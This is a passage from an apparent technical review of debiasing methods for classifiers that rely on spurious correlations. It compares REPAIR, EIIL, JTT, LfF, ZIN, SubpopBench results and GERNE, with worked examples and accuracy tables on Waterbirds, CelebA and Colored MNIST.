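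Debiasify's lead on Waterbirds is less certain. It scored 87.8%, and the paper lists 73.3% for ordinary training, 79.2% for BPA and 85.3% for Group DRO. Those last three scores are the same ones Seo and colleagues report for the reverse task, in which the model has to recognise the background and the bird is the spurious attribute. When the model had to recognise the bird, the same three methods scored 62.4%, 71.4% and 80.8%. Unless Debiasify was also recognising backgrounds, the comparison mixes two tasks.

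### Choosing a representation in advance

An earlier method makes plain how much depends on the choice of representation. Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, change the training data so that a chosen representation $\phi$ no longer predicts the label well. They define the bias of a dataset $D$ towards $\phi$ as

$$B(D, \phi) = 1 - \frac{R^*(D, \phi)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $R^*$ is the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach using only $\phi$, and $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the input. The bias is 0 if the representation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it reveals everything. In the pooled two-class Colored MNIST data, it would be about 0.39 for colour and 0.19 for shape.

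REPAIR gives each example a weight. It alternates between training a linear classifier on the weighted data and changing the weights to make the classifier's task harder, which favours examples it gets wrong. The researcher can then keep only the examples with the largest weights.

Li and Vasconcelos first tested this on their own Colored MNIST, in which each digit has a characteristic colour, using colour as $\phi$. When the colour correlation was strongest, a network trained on the original data was barely better than chance on grey digits. Resampling improved its accuracy.

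They then turned to videos of human actions. Many actions can be recognised from a single frame (a pool table suggests billiards, for example), so they chose features of single frames as $\phi$. Training a network on the resampled videos raised its average precision on 12 actions from another dataset from 61.5% to about 63%.

In both cases, the researchers had to know the shortcut in advance. With shape as $\phi$, the same procedure would favour digits whose shape disagrees with their label and teach the network to ignore shape. Li and Vasconcelos acknowledge that bias towards a representation is not always harmful, since recognising a scene may really depend on the objects in it. REPAIR needs no labels for individual examples, but someone must decide which information the model should not use.

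Clustering an ERM model's representation automatically treats whatever dominates it as spurious. That assumption is wrong on Lin and colleagues' reversed Colored MNIST, where colour is the core feature. The pooled data follow the same distribution as in the ordinary version, so the sampling method would build the same two environments on average, and IRM would learn to discard colour.

### When the clusters follow something else

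The clusters may also capture the core feature along with the spurious one. Drawing equal numbers of each label from a cluster makes every feature that defines the cluster useless for predicting the label. Suppose each cluster in Colored MNIST held a single combination of colour and shape. The minority images would still be the 15% whose colour disagrees with the label, and shape would be right for three quarters of them. But the images drawn from the same clusters to balance them would have the wrong shape three quarters of the time. In $D_{\text{balance}}$, colour and shape would then each agree with the label only half the time. ERM reached 65.7% on the real $D_{\text{balance}}$, so this did not happen to any great extent, but finer clusters would make it more likely.

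The purity figures that *Out of Spuriousity* reports for CelebA do not show whether its clusters follow gender or hair colour, because the two attributes are so strongly correlated in the data. The paper reports that eight clusters were 97.3% pure in gender and 97.0% pure in hair colour, and takes this as evidence that they follow gender more closely. But by its own counts, 96.4% of the 74,560 training images show either blond women or non-blond men. Clusters that followed hair colour perfectly would therefore be about 96% pure in gender, and clusters that followed gender perfectly would be about 96% pure in hair colour.

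BPA and Debiasify cluster within each class so that the clusters don't just reproduce the classes. The clusters can still follow a harmless attribute, such as pose or lighting. Whether this hurts accuracy seems to depend on the method. For six CelebA attributes on which ordinary training showed little gender bias, BPA still raised average worst-group accuracy from 81.0% to 84.1%. But with groups defined by hair colour and age, where ERM already did well, PruSC lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.2% to 82.0%.

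The number of clusters matters most when it is too small to separate the rare groups. On CelebA, PruSC gave low and unstable results with fewer than eight clusters and stable results with eight or more. BPA's results levelled off at four clusters per class. Debiasify's worst-group accuracy on double chins rose from 72.1% with two clusters per class to 78.7% with eight and 83.1% with 16, but on Waterbirds it was higher with eight than with 16.

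Debiasify sets the number of clusters by adding them until the variation within clusters falls below a threshold. Bayasi and colleagues tuned that threshold separately for each dataset and for different CelebA tasks, which gave eight clusters per class on CelebA and Waterbirds and two on Fitzpatrick. Someone with a new dataset would have to choose the threshold without group labels.

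## How biased the reference model has to be

Annotation-free methods assume that the reference model, or its representation, depends more on the spurious attribute than on the core feature. If ensuring this requires already knowing the shortcut, these methods still need prior knowledge to choose the reference model, even though they don't need annotations. Creager and colleagues tested how much EIIL depends on that choice by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST.

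### Changing which cue is stronger

The level of label noise determines which cue ERM learns. Flipping fewer than the usual 25% of labels makes shape more reliable, while colour stays 85% reliable in the pooled training data. The two cues are equally reliable at 15% noise.

On Colored MNIST, EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the supplied environments when label noise was above 20%. Between 10% and 20%, it scored lower than IRM but higher than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. The change is probably gradual because a network uses both color and shape when they are about equally reliable.

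EIIL fails when its reference model relies on shape, because splitting the data by that model's errors makes shape look unstable, so IRM discards it. At 10% noise, IRM would then follow colour and score 10% at test, while ERM would follow shape and score 90%.

When Creager and colleagues used a hand-coded colour rule as the reference, EIIL did well at every noise level. The failures at low noise therefore came from the reference model, not from the search for environments. But a rule that extracts the colour of every image annotates the images automatically, and combining those annotations with the class labels gives the four groups that Group DRO needs. Anyone who can write such a rule can therefore use a method that requires annotations.

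An experiment by Lin and colleagues has the same turning point, although they do not present it that way. They generated data in which a core feature agrees with the label at a constant rate and a spurious feature agrees with it less often in the second half of the period than in the first. The table gives each feature's average agreement with the label, before added noise, and the accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

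| Core feature agrees (%) | Spurious feature agrees (%) | ERM | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85 | 57.3 | 16.8 |
| 90 | 90 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| 90 | 95 | 23.4 | 53.8 |
| 80 | 85 | 25.8 | 49.2 |
| 80 | 90 | 15.1 | 56.4 |
| 80 | 95 | 7.6 | 59.4 |

EIIL does worse than ERM only in the first row, where the core feature is the better predictor in the pooled data. Its advantage is small when the two features are equally predictive and grows as the spurious feature gets stronger. EIIL is therefore most useful where ERM fails badly, but it can do much worse than ERM where ERM already relies mostly on the core feature.

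The reference model doesn't have to ignore the core feature completely. Suppose that when colour and shape conflict in standard Colored MNIST images, the model follows colour in a random share of them and shape in the rest, and that its errors form the second environment.

| Conflicts in which the model follows colour | Colour matches label, first / second environment | Shape matches label, first / second environment |
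|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% / 0% | 75% / 75% |
| 80% | 97% / 25% | 80% / 53% |
| 60% | 94% / 45% | 84% / 36% |
| 0% | 85% / 85% | 100% / 0% |

At about 60%, the two cues look equally unstable. Below that, shape varies more between the environments than colour does, so an invariant learner is more likely to discard shape, the core feature. Even at 80%, shape is more reliable in one environment than in the other, so the IRM penalty will discourage the model from using it. A moderately biased reference model can therefore identify the right shortcut and still make the core feature harder to keep.

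### Stopping at the right moment

Creager and colleagues suspect that a partly trained reference model worked better on Waterbirds because ERM relies mainly on easy features, such as the background, early in training, but in practice it is hard to know when to stop training it.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, varied the reference model's number of training steps and found that EIIL worked on Waterbirds only when that model was underfitted. On validation data with the same bias as the training data, EIIL was more accurate with a reference model trained for 500 steps (95.8%) than with one trained for 100 (94.7%), but the 100-step model led to better test results. In their main comparison, which tuned every method on validation data with this bias, EIIL scored 68.6% on waterbirds on land, compared with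 72.8% for ERM.

Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data that contains the kind of shift expected at test time, and picking a reference model that does much worse on that data than on the training data. This would work without a group label for every training image, but someone has to know what kind of shift to expect and collect data that contains it.

Just Train Twice (JTT) also depends on when the first model stops training. It trains this model by ordinary ERM, usually stopping early, and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model with more weight on those examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) stresses that the first model is regularized but not deliberately trained to rely on the shortcut.

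If JTT's first model classified Waterbirds by background alone, it would misclassify the 240 bias-conflicting images. Giving each of them 19 times the weight of the other images would make the two backgrounds count equally within each class. A much larger weight would make the second model associate waterbirds with land. The right weight depends on how rare the bias-conflicting examples are, which the user does not know in advance. Creager and colleagues note that JTT tunes the weight on a validation set with group labels.

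*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) similarly objects that JTT's first model may overfit the training data and that wrongly inferred groups may prevent EIIL's second stage from learning an invariant model.

### Training a model to be biased

Learning from Failure (LfF) does not depend on stopping early. It changes the first model's loss so that the model keeps relying on whatever it learned first. *Learning from Failure* (2020) uses generalized cross-entropy for this, which Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, write as

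$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. Once the model starts to rely on the background, it gives birds on the unusual background a low $p$, so they do little to correct it.

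LfF trains the debiased model at the same time. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, give the weight of each example in its loss as

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased model's cross-entropy loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is the debiased model's. Take a waterbird on land to which the biased model gives a 5% probability of being a waterbird and the debiased model gives 50%. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 95% and 80%, the losses are 0.05 and 0.22, and the weight is 0.19. The bird on land counts about four times as much.

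The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "be different" supervision, because it forces the final model to differ from an intentionally biased one. But the final model can differ from the biased one and still be wrong. On Colored MNIST, if bias-conflicting images are weighted more than 17 times as heavily as the others, predicting the opposite of what the colour indicates becomes more accurate on the weighted data than predicting from shape.

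The weights can also keep a model in that state. Suppose the biased model assigns the correct label a probability of 95% on a bias-aligned image and 5% on a bias-conflicting one, while the debiased model assigns it 5% and 95%. The weights are then 0.017 and 0.983, so the bias-conflicting image counts 58 times as much. This may explain LfF's test score of 90.0% in Creager and colleagues' experiment. Lin and colleagues got only 21.2% with LfF on the same benchmark, slightly above ERM's 14.5%, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the settings.

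Han and colleagues avoid this feedback by training the biased model first and fixing the weights. Their method, DPR, draws each training example with probability proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the biased model's probability for the correct label. An example with $p = 0.05$ comes up 19 times as often as one with $p = 0.95$. They report an accuracy gain of about 21% over ERM on bias-conflicting test images from BFFHQ, a face dataset in which 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting.

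DPR still depends on how confident the biased model is. If $p$ were 1 for every bias-aligned example and 0 for all others, DPR would draw only bias-conflicting examples, and in a two-class task a model could fit them perfectly by reversing the shortcut. Han and colleagues include a temperature setting to adjust the biased model's confidence and initialize the second model with the biased model's parameters.

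In XRM, Pezeshki and colleagues train each of two networks on half of the data, so that its predictions on the other half cannot come from memorised labels. They choose the networks' settings by counting the mistakes that the networks copy from each other, which requires no group labels. They also use the chosen pair to divide the validation data into environments. Counting copied mistakes removes much of the guesswork about when to stop training, but the count cannot be used to tell which feature caused them. If both networks learned the core feature first, they would get the examples with noisy labels wrong.

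### When the shortcut is not learned first

Early stopping and generalized cross-entropy both strengthen whatever a network learns first, so they work only if the network learns the shortcut first. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) states LfF's premise that a spurious attribute is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the core feature.

*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) provides some support from medical images. It used X-rays in which the source of the image correlated with pneumonia. The source was easier to learn than the disease, so a network trained to detect pneumonia quickly came to rely on it. A network trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of relying on pneumonia, although the correlation was the same.

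In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how the difficulty of features affects the order in which a model learns them. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some positions and defines the label, while the spurious feature is a simpler function of other positions that agrees with the label with probability $\lambda$. This lets them control the difficulty of each feature separately.

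They derive why an early shortcut delays learning of the core feature. Once part of the network predicts as well as possible from the spurious feature, most examples already have a low loss. The gradient for learning the core feature then shrinks to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times its size without the spurious correlation, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of examples on which the two features agree. This factor is 0.36 at 90% agreement and 0.19 at 95%. With a strong, simple shortcut, the network therefore stays biased for a long time, and a model stopped during that time is a good reference.

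When both features were parities, each the product of all the values in its positions, there was a clear period when the network had learned the spurious feature but not the core one. The spurious feature used four positions and the core feature ten, and JTT identified the minority examples. Qiu and colleagues then used staircase functions, which combine products of increasing length, so a network can learn them gradually. With seven positions for the spurious feature and 14 for the core one, the network learned both at the same time.

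To measure how well the inferred minority group matched the true one, they divided the number of examples in both groups by the number in at least one. On the staircase data and on a set of composite images with a harder spurious feature, this score stayed below 0.5 for JTT and for SPARE, another method that uses an early model. If the two groups were the same size, a score below 0.5 would mean that fewer than two thirds of the inferred group belonged to the true one. Giving the inferred group more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

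Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks favour these methods because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. Success on Waterbirds or Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a shortcut nearly as complex as the task. However, the staircase data are artificial, so we can't use them to estimate how common such shortcuts are in practice.

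Kuang and colleagues point out that benchmarks are unusually favourable in another way. Every Waterbirds image has a background that suggests one of the labels, but in real data many examples have no feature that strongly suggests a label. By one of their measures, only 8% of examples in COCO, a large collection of web images, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk assessments, have such a feature, compared with 100% of examples in the benchmarks.

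The biased model can learn the core feature from the remaining examples. Its loss on them is then low, so LfF gives them little weight, even though they are the best source of information about the task. Kuang and colleagues tested this on versions of Colored MNIST that differ in how strong the bias is and how many images it affects. The last column shows LfF with their correction. All figures are average accuracy on a balanced test set, except in the last row, where the training data had no bias.

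| Bias in the training data | ERM | LfF | LfF with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in all images | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Strong, in few images | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| Weak, in few images | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

LfF helps only in the first row. In the other rows it lowers performance by more than 20 points, far more than the bias itself does. A user without attribute labels may be unable to tell which row applies.

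The correction destroys the core feature in the biased model's training data, so the model has little to learn except the shortcut. For images, it cuts each picture into patches and shuffles them, which removes the object's shape but leaves colours and textures. For text, it shuffles the words. Kuang and colleagues argue that this is practical because people usually know which feature they want a model to learn, even when they do not know the shortcut.

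The correction therefore also requires prior knowledge, but of the core feature rather than the spurious one. This knowledge is often easier to get than a list of possible shortcuts. But patch shuffling would not work if the shortcut were itself a shape, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. When few or no images were biased, the correction improved LfF but still left it slightly below ERM.

### What the impossibility result rules out

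Lin and colleagues' proof is about this need for outside knowledge. They also test ERM and LfF on Colored MNIST and the reversed version, where colour is the core feature.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST, test | Reversed version, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only IRM does well in both cases. ERM has the same limit as EIIL, since it relies on colour in both cases and is right in only one. Anyone who chooses ordinary training over a debiasing method is therefore also assuming which feature is core.

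Ease of learning alone does not show which feature is spurious. Colour is easier to detect than shape in both datasets, so a method that treats the easier feature as spurious chooses colour both times. That choice is reasonable only if easy features are usually spurious in similar data.

The proof does not rule out using knowledge that comes from the task itself. For Waterbirds, the alternative explanation of the data is that the labels describe the background and the birds merely correlate with them. Anyone who knows that the task is to classify birds can dismiss this explanation without annotating any images. Annotation-free methods can therefore save a lot of labelling, though they still need prior knowledge.

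That knowledge is hard to use in training, because knowing that the task is to classify the bird does not determine how many steps to train the reference model or which value of $q$ to choose. Those settings rely on a further assumption that the network will learn the background before the bird, which can be false even when the task is clear.

Lin and colleagues also state two conditions that the extra information must meet for their own method, ZIN, to work. However the data is divided using that information, the core features must predict the label in the same way in every group. For each spurious feature, at least one division must produce groups in which that feature predicts the label differently. These conditions exclude any variable that directly causes the label or results from it.

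EIIL violates the first requirement because it can assign each example to an environment separately, taking its label into account. It could therefore separate images whose shape matches the label from those whose shape does not, which would make shape look unstable. Only the reference model's bias leads it to use colour instead. ZIN can divide the data only by its extra variable. In Lin and colleagues' time-based experiment, that variable was the time of each example, and ZIN came within 0.7 points of IRM with the true environments in all six settings, including the one where EIIL scored 16.8%.

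The extra variable still has to suit the problem. On the land cover task, ZIN's accuracy in Africa was 66.1% with location but 62.5% with climate, which itself helps to predict land cover. On smile detection in CelebA, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one additional attribute, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. Seven annotations per portrait take substantial work to collect if they don't already exist, so this experiment mainly shows that labels for other attributes can partly replace missing gender labels.

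### Repairing the inferred environments

Repeating the inference can produce a more biased reference model. In *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Mishra and Liu (2022) ran EIIL's first stage, trained a new ERM model on only the larger environment, and used that model to divide the data again. Their results usually levelled off within nine rounds.

If the first split of Waterbirds moved 144 of the 240 bias-conflicting images, and no other images, into the smaller environment, the larger environment would be 2% bias-conflicting instead of 5%. A model trained on the larger environment would then rely more on the background and probably identify more of the remaining 96. If the first model had relied on the bird instead, the same process would strengthen reliance on the bird.

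Mishra and Liu's experiments show both outcomes. They put handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds and changed which background went with which digit at test time. When about 98.5% of the training images had the usual background, repetition clearly improved on EIIL, while IRM with the supplied environments failed to beat ERM. When about 85% did, ERM performed best, and repetition still improved on EIIL but did not catch up with IRM. As in EIIL's census experiment, much of the benefit came from balancing, since ordinary training with equal total weight on each inferred environment matched IRM.

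Huang and colleagues' method, EDNIL, replaces the fixed reference model with a network that continues to learn and has one output layer for each environment. Each example goes to the environment whose output layer predicts its label best, and that layer then trains on it. One term in the loss discourages splits by class. Another uses the invariant model, which trains at the same time, to keep the core feature from determining the split.

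On a Colored MNIST variant with 20% label noise, EDNIL and IRM with a perfect split both scored 75.2% when colour indicated the wrong label nine times in ten, while EIIL scored 63.1%. On waterbirds on land, EDNIL reached 78.6%, 10 points more than EIIL but 4.6 less than IRM with a perfect split. EDNIL's results also changed less than EIIL's with the length of the initial ERM training. On the census data, removing EDNIL's term that discourages splitting by class lowered accuracy under the reversed correlation from 77.5% to 41.3%. EDNIL still receives only inputs and labels, so Lin and colleagues' result applies to it.

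Even a perfectly biased reference model would not solve every problem. On the version of Colored MNIST with two shortcuts, Chen and colleagues got about 64% even with an exact split into majority and minority examples. SCILL, their finer way of dividing the data, scored 67.5% with an ordinary ERM reference and 70.2% with the true spurious rule. They chose the settings for these scores on data that resembled the test data. When they instead used data that resembled the training data, the true rule was no better than the ERM reference. How a method uses the reference model can therefore matter at least as much as how biased that model is.

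In their experiment on sentence pairs, Chen and colleagues used a reference model with hand-crafted syntactic features instead of relying on ERM to find the shortcut. Designing those features required knowing what kind of shortcut the data contained. SCILL's gains in this experiment therefore didn't require group labels, but still depended on much of the knowledge that an annotator would apply.

Newer work states such assumptions more explicitly but still relies on them. For example, Li and colleagues (2025) set a condition on the strength of the spurious feature. If the estimation error that Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived also applies to inferred environments, a weakly biased reference model would mean more data is needed, even when the model exposes the right shortcut.

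## Accuracy with and without labels

DecAug, which trains with environment labels, scores 69.6 ± 2.0% on Colored MNIST, and EIIL, which trains without them, scores 68.4 ± 2.7%. These scores are too close to rank. EIIL's figure averages ten runs, and even if DecAug's does too, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, almost as large as the 1.2-point gap. The order reverses when each method is compared with the IRM baseline in its own paper: DecAug gains 2.7 points and EIIL gains 2.9.

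Even if one method clearly outperformed the other, the result would not show how much the labels helped, because both methods build on IRM and change it in different ways. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training DecAug twice, once with the supplied environment numbers as context labels and once with inferred ones. Neither paper does this, and Colored MNIST is the only dataset they share. Studies that train many methods under the same conditions provide better evidence.

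### Three levels of annotation

The largest such study is SubpopBench, for which Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the best and reran it with three random seeds. All algorithms start from the same network on a given dataset, so the choice of network can't explain differences between them. The network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for most of the image datasets and the language model BERT for the two main text datasets. The 20 algorithms include IRM but not DecAug or EIIL.

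When the training attributes are unknown, methods that need groups use class labels as the groups instead. On Waterbirds, Group DRO then balances waterbirds against landbirds and ignores the backgrounds. This makes it a method for class imbalance, although it is still called Group DRO in the results.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. Each cell gives three scores: with attributes known in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. ReWeight is plain group reweighting, or class reweighting if the groups are unknown. DFR (deep feature reweighting) trains a network with ERM, then retrains only the last layer on a balanced validation set. The averages cover only these four datasets.

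| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 69.1 / 69.1 | 62.6 / 57.6 / 57.6 | 63.7 / 63.2 / 63.2 | 66.8 / 69.5 / 66.4 | 65.6 / 64.9 / 64.1 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 / 73.1 / 73.1 | 89.0 / 78.5 / 68.3 | 70.6 / 69.5 / 61.5 | 76.0 / 69.3 / 64.1 | 78.6 / 72.6 / 66.8 |
| ReWeight | 86.9 / 72.5 / 71.9 | 89.7 / 81.5 / 69.6 | 72.5 / 69.9 / 59.3 | 68.8 / 67.8 / 64.2 | 79.5 / 72.9 / 66.3 |
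| DFR | 91.0 / 89.0 / 89.0 | 90.4 / 86.3 / 73.7 | 69.6 / 66.5 / 64.4 | 68.5 / 63.8 / 63.8 | 79.9 / 76.4 / 72.7 |
| JTT | 72.0 / 71.0 / 71.2 | 70.0 / 66.0 / 48.3 | 64.3 / 64.3 / 51.0 | 69.1 / 68.4 / 65.1 | 68.9 / 67.4 / 58.9 |
| LfF | 75.2 / 74.7 / 75.0 | 53.0 / 53.0 / 53.0 | 51.0 / 50.3 / 42.2 | 63.6 / 63.6 / 57.3 | 60.7 / 60.4 / 56.9 |

ERM is a control here because it never uses attribute labels in training, so its scores can change only through model selection and chance. Where attributes are fully known, Yang and colleagues select models by worst-group accuracy on the test set to find the best score each algorithm can reach, which makes the first figure in each cell optimistic. Chance also affects the scores. On MultiNLI, ERM scores 2.7 points higher with selection on validation data than with selection on the test set.

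Group DRO loses 6.0 points on average without training labels, and ReWeight loses 6.6. ERM loses 0.7 from the same change, so training labels add roughly 5 or 6 points for Group DRO and ReWeight. Choosing models without group labels, which is separate from training them, lowers accuracy by about another 6 points.

The accuracy of JTT and LfF, which use a reference model's errors or losses, barely changes when attribute labels are removed from the training data, as expected. But neither method does well in any setting. Without any attribute labels, both average less than ERM. LfF beats ERM only on Waterbirds. JTT's gain on CelebA with labelled validation data comes with a standard deviation of 11.9 points. On these four datasets, replacing ERM with either method without any group labels would usually have lowered worst-group accuracy.

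DFR is the best of the six without labels, but its average depends heavily on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds validation set already has balanced backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The CelebA validation set is skewed like the training set, and DFR's score without labels is 15 points lower there. CRT (classifier re-training) is similar but retrains the last layer on class-balanced training data. Without labels, CRT averages 67.6% on the three datasets other than Waterbirds, and DFR averages 67.3%.

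Yang and colleagues also average over all 12 datasets, where Group DRO scores 69.6% with labels and 64.5% without. Those averages need care because, for three datasets, the summary table does not match the worst-group accuracy in the detailed results. On CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays from two hospitals, ERM scores 50.1% in the summary table but 0.0% on the worst group in the detailed table.

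SubpopBench probably understates the accuracy that labels make possible on Waterbirds. It reports 78.6% for Group DRO, far below the 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues reached, while other papers report 80.8% and 87.0%. Its hyperparameter search varied the learning rate, the batch size and the step size for group weights, but not the penalty on large parameters, which Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs. ReWeight's 86.9% under the same protocol also suggests that the labels allow higher accuracy. The results for Group DRO differ by up to 12 points, which is more than most of the gaps between labelled and unlabelled methods.

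The choice of pretrained network can matter more than either. Yang and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with several backbones and no attribute labels. ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 26.5%, for a vision transformer pretrained on image-caption pairs, to 82.7%, for one pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and their hashtags. The 82.7% is higher than Group DRO's score with full labels and a ResNet-50. If two papers use different backbones, the difference in their scores may come mostly from pretraining.

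Using labels to raise worst-group accuracy can also make a classifier worse by other measures. On CelebA, labelled Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but average accuracy falls from 95.1% to 91.4%. Precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, falls from 76.4% to 61.5% for the class where it is lower. Yang and colleagues find that, across many models, this lowest precision tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises.

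### Several shortcuts at once

SubpopBench treats each dataset as having one attribute to correct for. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, studied what happens with more than one. They compared a standard network with seven debiasing methods, five of which use bias labels during training.

RUBi trains a branch that predicts the class from the bias label alone, and uses its output to give more weight to examples whose class cannot be predicted from the bias. Learning Not to Learn (LNL) penalizes the network when a second branch can recover the bias label from the network's features. Of the five methods, LfF and spectral decoupling are the two that don't use labels. Spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs so that an easy feature does not stop the network from learning others.

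Their main dataset, Biased MNIST, places a digit in one cell of a 3 × 3 grid. Seven attributes correlate with the digit: the background colour, the digit's colour and position, the shape and colour of distracting objects in other cells, and the type and colour of a texture. Each attribute has ten possible values, and in training it takes the one typical of the digit 70% of the time and one of the other nine otherwise. In the test set, every value is equally likely. If the attributes vary independently, all seven agree with the digit in only about 8% of training images, so most images are bias-conflicting in at least one attribute.

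The table gives the average of the group accuracies, which is more lenient than worst-group accuracy. For GQA-OOD, the question-answering dataset, the average is over common and rare answers.

| Method | Bias labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | no | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Group upweighting | yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
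| RUBi | yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| LNL | yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRMv1 | yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| LfF | no | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

On CelebA, which has four groups, labels help Group DRO, upweighting and RUBi by 7 or 8 points, though spectral decoupling does as well without labels. On Biased MNIST, every method that uses labels does worse than the standard network, and LfF beats them all by at least 16 points.

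The Biased MNIST scores for labelled methods are averages over seven sets of runs, each with a different attribute labelled and the other six hidden. Models trained with Group DRO, upweighting or RUBi relied less on the labelled attribute but still used the hidden ones.

That alone doesn't explain why Group DRO scores 15 points below a network with no debiasing. One possible reason is that balancing the groups reduces the effective sample size. With one attribute labelled there are 100 groups, and balancing them weights an image with an unusual value 21 times as heavily as one with the typical value. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then about 37% of the number of images. With two attributes labelled it would be about 14%.

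Shrestha and colleagues tested more labels, adding one attribute at a time until all seven were known. Every labelled method remained less accurate than the standard network, and most got worse as labels were added. But upweighting, which uses such weights, did not get steadily worse, so lost data cannot fully explain the decline. Tuning may also contribute. All methods did best with a very weak penalty on large parameters, whereas Group DRO needs a strong one on CelebA. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that when several shortcuts are available, the settings that give the best accuracy let the network exploit some of them.

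The architecture also determines which attributes matter. An ordinary convolutional network can hardly use the digit's position, so the accuracy gaps between typical and unusual positions were only 2.2 to 8.7 points. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply coordinates, the gaps rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. Someone deciding which attributes to annotate therefore has to know which ones the network can use.

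The problem of what to annotate also arises in GQA-OOD, a more natural setting where questions about photographs have skewed answers. For example, if most bags are black, a model can guess a bag's colour without looking. Shrestha and colleagues tried four ways of defining the bias label, and the standard network scores 44.8% with all four.

| What the bias label records | Groups | Group DRO | Group upweighting | IRMv1 |
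|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is common or rare | 2 | 46.9 | 43.3 | 47.2 |
| Type of answer, such as colours | 115 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| The answer itself | 1,833 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 35.8 |
| Type of answer and main object | 133,328 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 33.8 |

Group DRO scores 46.9% with two groups and 19.4% with 133,328, but its worst score comes at 115 groups, so what the groups have in common must matter as well as how many there are. The two-group label is unusually favourable because the final score is the average over the same two groups. Even with that label, Group DRO scores only 2.1 points above the standard network, in a single run, and spectral decoupling reaches the same 46.9% without bias labels.

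Shrestha and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on methods without labels, but their results support the narrower claim that labelling some shortcuts among many can be worse than labelling none, at least for methods that reweight groups. LfF's lead comes from one artificial dataset. On CelebA it scored below the standard network, and its default setting gave 86% on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else. The methods without labels also used some annotation, since Shrestha and colleagues tuned all of them by group accuracy on validation data.

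### Scores from 2025

More recent work has narrowed the gap on the standard benchmarks. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) presents GERNE, a method that can run with or without attribute labels. Comparing GERNE with and without labels shows their effect more clearly than comparing two different methods.

At each step, GERNE draws two batches with equal numbers from each class. In the biased batch, attributes are as skewed within each class as in the training data. In the less biased batch they are closer to balanced, by an amount $c$ between 0 and 1. The loss extends the difference between the two:

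$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}} = \mathcal{L}_{lb} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{lb} - \mathcal{L}_b)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_b$ and $\mathcal{L}_{lb}$ are the losses on the biased and less biased batches, and $\beta$ sets how far to extrapolate. On average, this amounts to training on batches in which attribute $a$ makes up the following share of class $y$:

$$p_{\text{ext}}(a \mid y) = \alpha_{ya} + c\,(\beta + 1)\left(\frac{1}{A} - \alpha_{ya}\right)$$

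where $\alpha_{ya}$ is its share in the training data and $A$ is the number of attribute values. About 5% of the waterbirds in Waterbirds are on land. With $c = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, their share rises to 50%, the same as with ordinary balanced sampling. With $\beta = 2$ it rises to 72.5%, so the rare group becomes the common one.

Without labels, GERNE first trains an ERM model. Within each class, it ranks the examples by the probability this model gives to the correct class, and treats the fraction with the lowest probabilities as the minority group. Because it uses only the ranking, this method can work even if the model classifies every training example correctly.

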